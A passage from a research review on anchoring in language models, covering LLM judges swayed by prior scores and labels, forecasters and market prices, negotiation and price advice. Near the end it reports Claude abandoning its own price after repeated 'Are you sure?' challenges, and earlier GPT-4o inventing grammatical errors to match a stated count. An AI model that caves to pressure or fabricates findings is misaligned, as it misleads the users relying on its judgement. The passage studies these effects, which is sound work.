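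Kawada and Kellis didn't tell the models how often the tool or the user was wrong. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) varied reliability by using 132 real news outlets with published ratings. The researchers asked thirteen models a numerical question, told them that an outlet had given a different figure, and asked again. For pairs of outlets on the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet only 51% to 52% of the time.

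Part of the reason is that the models didn't use what they had learned about the outlets. When prompted to rate an outlet's reliability before answering, they gave ratings that matched the published ones moderately well (a correlation of 0.41), and the size of their shifts then followed their own ratings fairly closely (0.46). But the published ratings concern news in general, and a trustworthy newspaper may be no better a source than a dubious one for Haiti's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, so the correct difference in shifts between outlets could be small.

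A decisive experiment would set both the knowledge and the reliability itself. One way is to ask about the depth of an invented lake and supply the knowledge in the prompt, as the average of 1, 4 or 16 independent surveys with a typical error of 40 metres each. The model's uncertainty should then be 40, 20 or 10 metres. The prompt adds one more number, from a surveyor with a typical error of 10 metres, a surveyor with a typical error of 40 metres, or a random generator. The formula gives the correct anchoring index for every combination:

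| Earlier surveys | Surveyor, error 10 m | Surveyor, error 40 m | Random generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |

A model that used evidence well would roughly match the whole table. A model with a fixed nudge would have an index that fell from the top row to the bottom but stayed the same across each row, including in the last column. A model that mixed the two would have higher values for better surveyors and values above zero for the random generator. With 40 invented lakes, high and low anchors, and ten answers to each prompt, the experiment would need 7,200 answers per model.

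Its weakness is that a capable model may recognise a textbook exercise and calculate the weighted average. That would show that the model can combine numbers correctly when the prompt gives every error, which is easier than judging how far to trust a figure for the Portuguese library. A second version could use real facts, from well-known to obscure, and sort them by how much each model's answers vary without an anchor. The exact weights would be uncertain, but the index should still fall as the model's certainty or the source's stated error rises. For the random generator, it should stay at zero however obscure the fact.

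## Experiments on models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's work, for example by marking an essay, checking an answer or deciding whether a draft is good enough to publish. The judge's prompt may already contain a mark from an earlier round. That mark is harder to interpret than a random number, because whoever gave it has usually read the work, or an earlier version of it, so the judge has some reason to move towards it. But people usually ask for a second opinion because they want an independent one.

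### How earlier scores reach a judge

Many systems improve a text in rounds. A model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the model revises it until the score is high enough. If the software records each round, the judge may see the previous score next to the new draft. In systems that process each item in stages, the judge may see the label that an earlier classifier chose. A model that evaluates its own work may still have its last verdict in the conversation.

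A judge can also produce its own anchor. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when a model marks several qualities in one reply, a high mark for one tends to be followed by a high mark for the next. This may be because good texts are good in several ways, but asking for each mark in a separate conversation helps to show how much the earlier mark matters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, tried this and found it halved the influence of a shared overall impression.

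Labels can shift a judge's verdict even when they contain no score. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two summaries by the same language model, but one had a label attributing it to a traditional machine-learning system. Adding the labels moved 29% to 51% of the probability towards the verdict they favoured. A judge's own answer can also shift its verdict. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question themselves and use their answer as a reference, which made their verdicts better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

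How much weight an earlier score deserves depends on who gave it and which text it was given to. If the same model gave both scores, their errors are probably similar, so the earlier score adds little, though it can help average out some noise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored identical outputs three times and gave the same score each time in only 68.6% of cases. But *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable without making them more accurate. If the writer has revised the draft since the earlier score, that score applies to a different text.

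### Twenty texts with and without a low prior score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, with instructions to make them competent but not exceptional. Eight other models then scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance.

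Each judge model was given each text with three different prompts. The first included no information about earlier attempts, the second included a notice that the text was a revision, and the third also included an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score that a program had picked at random between 0 and 3.99. The researchers ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

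This table compares the full prompt with the one that had no information about earlier attempts:

| Judge | Change in average mark | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
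| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks, though for two of them the drop was tiny. The increases in acceptance for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance. A small drop in marks can still reduce acceptance noticeably if many marks are close to 4. Gemma's average mark fell much less than Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell further.

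The intervals are more trustworthy than those in many anchoring studies, because the researchers resampled the texts instead of treating every repeated answer as independent. They also show how much the results depend on the choice of texts, since Claude's average drop could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of a mark to more than a full mark. The average drop was only 0.05 for code reviews but about 0.3 for the other three types of text.

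The prior scores were random, but the prompt presented them as real evaluations, so in this reference's terms they were informative anchors, even though they were worthless. Kapetanovic and colleagues set out to test whether a judge's marks were independent of the earlier ones, and the drop shows that they weren't. It doesn't show that the judge reasoned badly, because the judge could not have detected that the earlier scores were random.

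### Whether the value of the prior score matters

Changing only the anchor's value in the prompt and checking whether the estimate moves with it can narrow down the cause. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran this dose-response test with GPT-4.1 on two of the texts, using prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

GPT-4.1's marks for a summary about relativity depended on the value of the prior score. Its average mark was 4.245 without a prior score and 3.817 with one, and each extra point on the prior score raised the mark by 0.267. This slope is enough to explain the whole drop. The four prior scores average 2.475, which is 1.77 below the 4.245 baseline, so moving 26.7% of the way towards each one would lower the average mark by 0.47. The actual drop was 0.43.

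On a piece of creative writing, showing the model a prior score lowered the average mark, but the value of that score seemed to make no difference. The average mark was 5.00 with no information, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. With a prior score, the probability that the mark began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, and it was practically the same for all four prior scores.

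The evidence for this flat response is weaker than it looks, because the slope was calculated from only the first digit of each mark. An average of 4.36 means that many marks had decimals. If GPT-4.1 moved about a quarter of the way from 5 towards each prior score, its marks would be roughly 4.0, 4.2, 4.5 and 4.7. These marks would follow the prior score closely, but the slope would be zero because they all begin with a 4.

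If the response really was flat, GPT-4.1 may have treated the prior score as a hint of earlier failure. Every prior score was below the acceptance threshold, so both 1.0 and 3.9 implied a failed attempt. The attempt number could have had the same effect, since a fourth attempt suggests three failures. Alternatively, the extra lines may have disturbed the judge regardless of what they meant. GPT-4.1 had given this text the maximum mark, so any disturbance could only lower it. That can't fully explain the results across the experiment, though, because marks also fell for 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and text with baselines between 3.0 and 4.5.

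A slope suggests that the prior score itself shifted the judge's mark, but it doesn't show that the shift was mechanical. A judge that treated the prior score as a careful measurement would also give a lower mark after seeing a 1.0 than after seeing a 3.9. Giving the prior score a weight of 0.267 would be correct if the earlier evaluator's typical error were about 1.7 times the judge's.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to put an irrelevant number in the same template, for instance by replacing the prior score with "Queue time: 2.7 seconds". The two tests together give a different pattern for each explanation:

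| Explanation | Prior score of 1.0 or 3.9 | Queue time of 1.0 or 3.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hint of earlier failure | Same drop for both | No drop |
| Prior score used as a measurement | Larger drop for 1.0 | No drop |
| Mechanical anchoring | Larger drop for 1.0 | Larger drop for 1.0 |
| Disturbance from extra lines | Same drop for both | Same drop for both |

Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run this control. The results for the two texts may also have different explanations. Neither text is a random sample of GPT-4.1's behaviour, and the researchers chose the creative one because it had shown a large effect.

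### Asking for analysis or adding a warning

The researchers tried two instructions to protect GPT-4.1's marks on the relativity summary. In one, they asked the model to analyse the text criterion by criterion before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notices.

| Instruction | Mark without prior score | Mark with prior score | Drop | Slope |
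|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | 0.429 | 0.267 |
| Analyse each criterion | 4.458 | 3.825 | 0.633 | 0.506 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.500 | 4.043 | 0.457 | −0.007 |

Neither instruction reduced the drop. Written analysis increased it by almost half and nearly doubled the slope, so the mark depended more on the prior score. It also used about 18% more tokens.

With the warning, GPT-4.1's mark for the relativity summary no longer varied much with the prior score, but it was still almost half a point lower than with no prior score. This is the pattern reported for the creative text. Perhaps the warning stopped GPT-4.1 from using the number but not from inferring that the text had failed before.

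The warning raised the average mark whether or not the prompt contained a prior score. With a prior score, the average was 3.82 without the warning and 4.04 with it, enough to change the outcome from rejection to acceptance. Those two averages alone would have made the warning look successful. A test of a mitigation therefore also needs a baseline with the same instruction and no anchor. These results come from one model and one text, and this report covers the wider evidence on instructions to ignore a number later.

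### Wrong labels in a compliance check

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real messages from a company's compliance system. People had labelled each one compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had chosen the right label for 219 of them (49.66%) and the wrong one for 222.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge each of the 222 wrongly labelled messages with and without the classifier's label. It found the correct label 21.62% of the time on its own, but only 11.26% of the time when it saw the wrong one. A revision notice without a label did not lower accuracy, which was 22.97%.

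For the other 219 messages, they replaced the classifier's correct label with a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly on its own.

The warning worked better here than on the relativity summary. On the 219 messages, accuracy with the warning was 74.43% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw a wrong label. But on the 222 messages, seeing the wrong label still reduced corrections from 29.73% to 22.52%. Step-by-step analysis raised corrections to 36.94% without a label, but corrections fell to 22.52% with a label.

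All of these tests showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels. A judge that gives labels any weight will always lose accuracy in such a test, even if giving them weight is sensible. In ordinary use about half of the labels would have been right, and the researchers never tested GPT-4.1 with a correct one. Converting their percentages into numbers of messages shows what is missing:

| | Correct when the original label was wrong (222) | Correct when the original label was right (219) | Total correct (441) |
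|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels alone | 0 | 219 | 219 (49.7%) |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 48 | 167 | 215 (48.8%) |
| GPT-4.1 with the original label | 25 | Not tested | Unknown |

Seeing the original labels reduced GPT-4.1's correct answers on the wrongly labelled messages by 23. Its total would stay the same if seeing the correct labels raised its score on the other messages by 23, from 167 to 190.

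This is plausible. On the wrongly labelled messages, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the classifier 76 times on its own and 41 times when it saw the label, a fall of 46%. If correct labels were equally persuasive, they would resolve about 24 of its 52 disagreements on the correctly labelled messages, for a score of 191 there and a total of 216. But the random wrong labels removed only about 8% of disagreements. At that rate, the score would be 171 and the total 196. The classifier's real labels are probably a better guide than the random ones to how persuasive a correct label would be, since GPT-4.1 often made the same mistakes as the classifier.

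GPT-4.1's own verdicts were also no more accurate than the classifier's labels when the two disagreed. On its own, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the classifier on 128 messages. The classifier was right on 52 of these, GPT-4.1 was right on 48, and both were wrong on 28. A Bayesian judge with these figures would therefore give the labels substantial weight.

However, breaking even wouldn't make GPT-4.1 a useful judge, because the company could get 219 messages right by keeping the original labels and not paying for a second opinion. A judge is useful when it catches the classifier's mistakes, and GPT-4.1 caught half as many when it saw the label. The balance could also differ in ordinary traffic, because none of the 219 correctly labelled messages was compliant.

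### When the supplied mark is right

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested something close to the missing condition. Three models marked 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, with or without being shown the rounded mark from human reviewers. The prompt attributed this mark to a specialised screening model and told the models to treat it as a Bayesian prior and adjust it only in response to substantial evidence.

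Accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt layout selected for the main comparison. For Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model, it rose from 64% to 84%. But this test has the opposite problem to the compliance check, because every supplied mark is right. Any movement towards the marks therefore improves accuracy, and a judge that only copied them would get a perfect score.

To check for copying, Preiss and Yang also gave Llama-3.1-8B each of the four possible marks in turn for every paper. Its final mark matched the supplied one 31.89% of the time. That is only slightly more than the 25% expected from a judge that ignored the supplied marks, since its mark for each paper would match one of the four. The correlation between supplied and final marks was 0.32, so the supplied marks did have some influence.

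The extra text may have had effects of its own. At the lowest of the three temperatures in the main analysis, showing Llama-3.1-8B the correct human mark led it to fix 21 wrong marks but abandon 21 right ones, so its accuracy stayed at 58%. A pull towards the correct mark can't explain the 21 changes away from it.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions when given no solution, the correct solution or a false one. One of the five, DeepSeek-V3.2, had made the false solutions by changes such as flipping a sign or doubling the main value. The average error of the models' combined mark, as a share of the marks available, was 0.127 with no solution, 0.083 with the correct one and 0.316 with the false one.

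A false solution therefore harmed marking about four times as much as a correct one helped. On these figures, providing solutions improves marking as long as fewer than about 19% of them are wrong, well below the 50% of labels that were wrong in the compliance check. The prompt told the judges to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict, so they may have been following instructions even when they judged that the solution might be wrong. False solutions affected the judges' rankings of the answers less than their marks. The correlation with human rankings was 0.77 with false solutions and 0.85 with no solution.

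### Scored reference answers

A reference answer often comes with a score, which gives the judge both an example and a number. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied that score from 1 to 5. They tested five judges on two collections of 2,780 and 2,001 responses that people had already marked.

When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the responses they were judging scores close to that one. This could reflect anchoring on the score or use of the reference text, because the two changed together. A reference with a score of 2 was written to fit the description of a 2, so it was a worse answer than one with a higher score. To isolate the effect of the score, the researchers would have had to keep one reference answer and change only its score.

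Showing the judges a reference answer with the full 5 points changed 35% to 49% of the scores they had given without a reference. Reversing the order of the scoring guide changed about 23% of GPT-4o's scores on the same collections. The full-mark references also brought the judges into close agreement with people, generally closer than references with lower scores did, because a good answer gave the judges useful information. A study that counted changed scores as bias would still rank these references as a worse problem than reversing the guide.

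Scored examples can also bring a model's marks closer to human marks without improving how it ranks the work. In another experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, models marked physics essays out of 100. Their average was 52.4, compared with 66.3 for human markers. After the researchers added five sets of example essays with their human marks, the average rose to 64.0, but the spread of the marks became narrower than that of the human marks. The error of the combined mark fell to 3.2 points, while agreement with people about which essays were better stayed close to zero. The models seem to have learned only which marks people usually give. There may have been little else to learn, because the human markers hardly agreed with one another about the ranking either.

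Judges can also give a reference too little weight. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told judges to grade answers only by whether they matched the reference, then replaced correct references with wrong ones. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this matching task fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random replacements.

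This pattern resembles evidence use, since GPT-4o gave less weight to a reference that conflicted with its prior knowledge, especially an implausible one. But the task was to compare two answers, not to decide which was true, so a tendency that would protect a judge from a bad source made it fail to follow its instructions. The pattern may also explain why the physics judges deferred to false solutions, since a judge's own answer to a calculation, without written working, is probably less certain than its recall of a famous fact. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and prompts.

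Other people's answers don't always pull a judge towards them. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer with and without the views of six invented people. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six were right and lower ones when all six were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o, did the reverse. This may be a contrast effect, with correct views making the flaws in a weak answer easier to notice. Giving the judges the benchmark's correct answer helped more clearly, increasing the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points on a five-point scale.

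### Prompts that state the number of errors

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested the effect of stating a number in the prompt. Six models looked for grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven errors. The prompt gave either no number of errors, the true number, two more than the true number, or two fewer.

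The high and low numbers were always four apart, so dividing the change in the reported count by four gives the anchoring index:

| Model | Change in reported errors | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The user stated the number of errors as a fact and asked the model to find them all, so an index of 0.9 isn't the strong evidence of mechanical anchoring that it would be if the number had come from a random generator. The GPT and Claude models may have taken the number as true, or as an instruction to list that many errors. Yang notes that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following instructions or copying. The Gemini models reported too few errors with every prompt, so their low indices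 may reflect a general tendency to list few errors rather than greater resistance to the number.

The lists of errors are more informative than the totals. If a model used the number in the prompt as evidence, it might search harder and find errors it had missed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated that there were six, it listed the same error and five invented ones, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

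Yang measured this on a larger scale with two scores. The first compares only the totals:

$$\text{count score} = \frac{2 \times \min(\text{reported}, \text{true})}{\text{reported} + \text{true}}$$

A model gets a perfect count score of 1 if it reports four errors in a passage with four, even if it picked the wrong four. The correction score compares the model's corrections with those of human annotators. On 83 of the passages, stating the true number of errors in the prompt raised the count score by 0.22 on average but the correction score by only 0.04. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from giving the model the answer.

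In a separate analysis of all 123 passages, which matched the models' descriptions of errors to the annotators' corrections, every model scored higher when the prompt understated the number of errors by two than when it gave the true number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.56 with the low number and 0.51 with the true one. This measure penalises false alarms more than missed errors, so a model that lists only the errors it is most sure of does well. The low number helped because it made the list shorter, not because it was good information about the passage.

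Yang tested numbers only two above or below the truth, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect changes as the number moves further away. Larger numbers would help show whether a model treats the number as evidence or as a quota. If the prompt claimed that four sentences contained 40 errors, a model that treated the number as evidence should give it less weight, while one that treated it as a quota would keep inventing errors until it had 40.

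## Experiments on models used as forecasters and advisers

A forecaster estimates the probability of a future event, and other estimates of it are often already available. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 55 cents implies a probability of about 55%. Forecasting sites publish the median forecast of their users. Both numbers are evidence, because the traders and users may know things the model doesn't.

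Anchoring is especially hard to recognise when a price already reflects everything the model knows. The price then has an evidential weight of 1, so a perfect Bayesian would repeat it, and so would a model that copied any number in its prompt. A model that ignored the price would avoid anchoring but lose its best evidence.

A model can also score well by copying the market price. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) looked at 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that can supply models with the market price. The benchmark's best early model had seen the prices and scored 0.109 on these questions.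 The prices alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying them.

### Forecasts revised after a crowd median

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now long out of date. The models forecast 31 questions from a tournament on the site Metaculus, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before 2024. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The researchers then gave each model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its own as appropriate. In the prompt, they noted that single forecasters rarely beat the crowd, but warned against relying on the crowd too much.

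| Model | Brier score before | After seeing the median | Simple average of first forecast and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but a simple average of each model's first forecast and the human median was significantly better. The models would therefore have done better by moving halfway to the median every time than by choosing how far to move.

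The comparison doesn't show whether they moved too little or too far. Suppose GPT-4 always moved the same share of the distance. Its Brier score, plotted against that share, would form a U-shaped curve that starts at 0.17 for no movement and passes through 0.13 at the halfway point. A score of 0.14 could be on either side of the curve's lowest point. If the human medians scored better than 0.14 on their own, GPT-4 must have moved less than halfway, but if they scored worse, it may have moved too far. It may also have moved a lot on some questions and little on others for no good reason.

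The models made larger revisions when they were further from the median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. A model that always moved the same fraction of the way to the median would have a correlation of 1, whether that fraction was 10% or 90%, so a high correlation doesn't show careful weighing.

### Overuse and added value

The overuse test described earlier can tell these cases apart if the outcome is used in place of the true answer. In this invented example, a model forecasts six events without seeing a price, then forecasts them again in a new conversation that includes the price. Each forecast moves two-thirds of the way to the price.

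| Event | Forecast without price | Price | Forecast with price | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast | Price minus forecast | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
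| 6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The last three columns use the forecast made with the price. The products average about −0.012, and a negative average indicates overuse. But six events are far too few to rely on. If event 2 had happened, the average would have been positive. It would take about 60 events like these for an average of this size to be twice its standard error.

The same data show what the model adds to the price. Let $c$ be the price and $q$ the model's forecast after seeing it, and consider the blend $c + k(q - c)$, which keeps a multiple $k$ of the model's departure from the price. The value of $k$ with the lowest Brier score is

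$$k = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{B_c - B_q}{2D}$$

where $B_c$ and $B_q$ are the Brier scores of the price and the model, and $D$ is the average squared gap between them. If $k$ is 0, the model's departures from the price are worthless. Between 0 and 1, they contain information but are too large, so the model should have stayed closer to the price. Above 1, they are too small, and the model overused the price.

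In the invented set, the price has a Brier score of 0.212, the model has a Brier score of 0.178 and $D$ is 0.01, so $k$ is about 2.2. The model should have stayed about 22 points from the price instead of 10, moving 28% of the way to the price instead of 67%. A model that copies every price has no departures to score, and its Brier score equals the market's.

The formula can also be used to check published results quickly. Whenever a model scores worse than the price it was shown, $k$ is below 0.5, and moving all its forecasts slightly towards the price would have improved its score. Before estimating $k$, researchers should average several answers to each question, as in the overuse test. They should then test the blend on different questions, because the best $k$ for past questions will always look good on those questions.

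### Forecasts with and without the market price

Alur and colleagues tested their forecasting system on the 76 market questions with and without the price, and with and without news search. When they withheld the price, they blocked the largest prediction-market sites so the system couldn't look it up.

| | Price withheld | Price supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

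The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model did worse than the price it had been given, so it should have stayed closer to that price. With search, the model beat the price whether or not it had seen it. The right weight for the same price therefore depends on what else the model knows, as the formula for evidential weight predicts.

Alur and colleagues measured what their system added by finding the blend of its forecasts and market prices that best predicted the outcomes. On the 76 questions, the forecasts got a weight of 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00. This weight is $k$, but the method didn't allow values above 1, so it couldn't have detected overuse. On a harder set of 322 actively traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111. The best blend still gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106, so a forecaster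 can be less accurate than the market and still improve predictions when combined with it.

When a system forecasts events that are already over, its search results may reveal what happened, and this leak can make the system appear to add information that the market lacked. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. Removing every answer that their checker flagged hardly changed the system's score.

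The wording around a price can change how much a model uses it. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used 856 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to ask GPT-5.1 whether companies would say particular words on their earnings calls. The model had recent news and the transcript of the company's previous call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model, no price | 0.199 |
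| Model, price included as plain text | 0.167 |
| Model, told to treat the price as a prior and update it | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price, 30% model told to update the price | 0.139 |

GPT-5.1 scored worse than the price with both wordings, so its departures from the price were too large. The last three scores imply a $k$ of about 0.27 for the model told to update, so its departures contained some information but were three to four times too large. The departures were worst when the market was confident. When the price was 70% or more, the model's forecast was below 50% in 14 cases, and the price was closer to the outcome in 13 of them.

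The blend scored only about 0.001 better than the market price. The paper's text gives a worse score for the market (0.144) than its tables do, and using that score would make the advantage larger.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared more elaborate forecasting systems on ForecastBench questions, with the crowd's forecast in the prompt where one existed. On the market questions, neither Murphy's own system nor two leading rivals, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, performed significantly differently from repeating the crowd's forecast. On questions with no crowd forecast, such as whether a share price would rise, Murphy's system and Grok clearly beat a simple baseline. A high overall score on such a benchmark can therefore reflect forecasting skill on some questions and copying the crowd's forecast on others.

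Withholding the price avoids this problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from always giving the overall rate of "yes" outcomes. This shows that the models' estimates contained some information about the outcomes, but not whether that information would have improved a market's forecasts.

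The comparison is also unfair if the market price reflects later news than the model had access to. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) compared forecasts from 15 models that hadn't seen any prices with market prices from the date each model's training data ended. The models were still substantially less accurate. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark design with only simulated results so far, uses the market price when forecasts are due. It leaves out markets with little trading because their prices can be noisy.

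### False, stale and shuffled prices

None of these comparisons can show why a model moved towards a market price. A model that moved the same distance towards any number could score well if that happened to be about the right weight to give market prices. To find out, researchers have to vary how informative the price is.

Replacing a true price of 60% with a false one of 80% is not enough to tell anchoring from evidence use, because the model can't distinguish the false price from a true one, as with the wrong labels in the compliance check. The replacement does show how much harm a bad data feed could do, and whether the model detects a conflict between the price and the news.

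A better test keeps the 80% and changes its description. One prompt presents it as today's price in a busy market, another as that market's price three months ago, and a third as the price of an unrelated contract. A model that uses prices as evidence should shift its estimate less for the old price, especially if there has been important news since, and not at all for the unrelated one. A mechanically anchored model would shift equally for all three. Researchers can easily make the third prompt by shuffling real prices between questions, as long as the prompt states that the price belongs to another question.

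Real markets also differ in quality. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that market prices overstate how often people achieve their own goals, by about 3.5 percentage points relative to comparison markets. A forecaster that used evidence well would discount a 70% price slightly more if the market were about whether someone will finish a marathon than if it were about an election.

*Profit Mirage* (2025) changed the prices, market indicators and news shown to financial agents to test whether they were remembering what happened instead of analysing the market. An agent may be relying on memory if its prediction stays the same after the inputs change. The same check would detect answers a model already knew in a false-price test.

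### Price negotiation

In a negotiation, the other side chooses the anchor for its own benefit. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from online classified adverts. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They measured the buyer's utility, which is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 if it pays the highest price the researchers considered acceptable.

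The higher opening raised the final price for all four ordinary models tested. The researchers then tried two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, as buyers:

| Buyer | Loss of utility, no warning | Loss of utility, warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, but their results are mixed. QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 with or without the warning, while o1 did no better than GPT-4o until it was warned. The warning tells the buyer that the seller's opening price is a poor guide to what the seller will accept, so a buyer using evidence should then give the opening price less weight, as o1 did.

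Without the warning, an opening price is an informative anchor, because sellers who open high often hold out for more. The instruction may also have changed how the seller bargained afterwards. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the instructed seller opened $200 higher and the final price was $300 higher. Even if the buyer had raised its final price by the full increase in the opening price, that would explain only $200 of the difference. The experiment shows that the tactic works on models, but it doesn't show how much of its success comes from anchoring.

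### Advice about a price

The pricing experiment by Cohen and Hage-Youssef also varied when the model was given the suggested price. The product was a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. Without a suggestion, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average. The table combines all the sources. Its second column shows the average change in Claude's recommendation divided by the distance from $63.71 to the suggested price.

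| Suggested price | Share of distance moved, suggestion given first | Exact adoption, suggestion given first | Exact adoption after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 | 13% | 2.9% | 83.5% |
| $52 | 46% | 23.2% | 99.6% |
| $78 | 45% | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| $100 | 15% | 0.1% | 63.6% |
| $160 | 5% | 0% | 12.6% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the suggestion came first, Claude's estimates moved almost halfway towards nearby prices and hardly at all towards absurd ones, much like the Bayesian's in the earlier example with gross mistakes. GPT-5.4 Mini followed the same general pattern, but its estimates moved more. From an average of $56.97, they moved 88% of the way towards $70 and 12% towards $160.

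The researchers also tested whether the models relied more on a suggestion when they had less information, by making the costs and target margin in the product description vague or leaving some figures out. The size of the shifts changed only modestly and did not always increase. But the models' recommendations without a suggestion varied about as much as before, so the vaguer descriptions may not have made the models less certain.

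### "Are you sure?"

In the other half of the experiment, Claude recommended a price before receiving the suggestion. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and gave the same suggestion from the same source. The last column of the table shows how often Claude adopted the exact price suggested. For the $100 suggestion, the adoption rate rose from almost zero to nearly two-thirds. If Claude did not adopt the price, the user repeated the suggestion more forcefully, up to four times. By the end, Claude recommended $160 in 83% of conversations.

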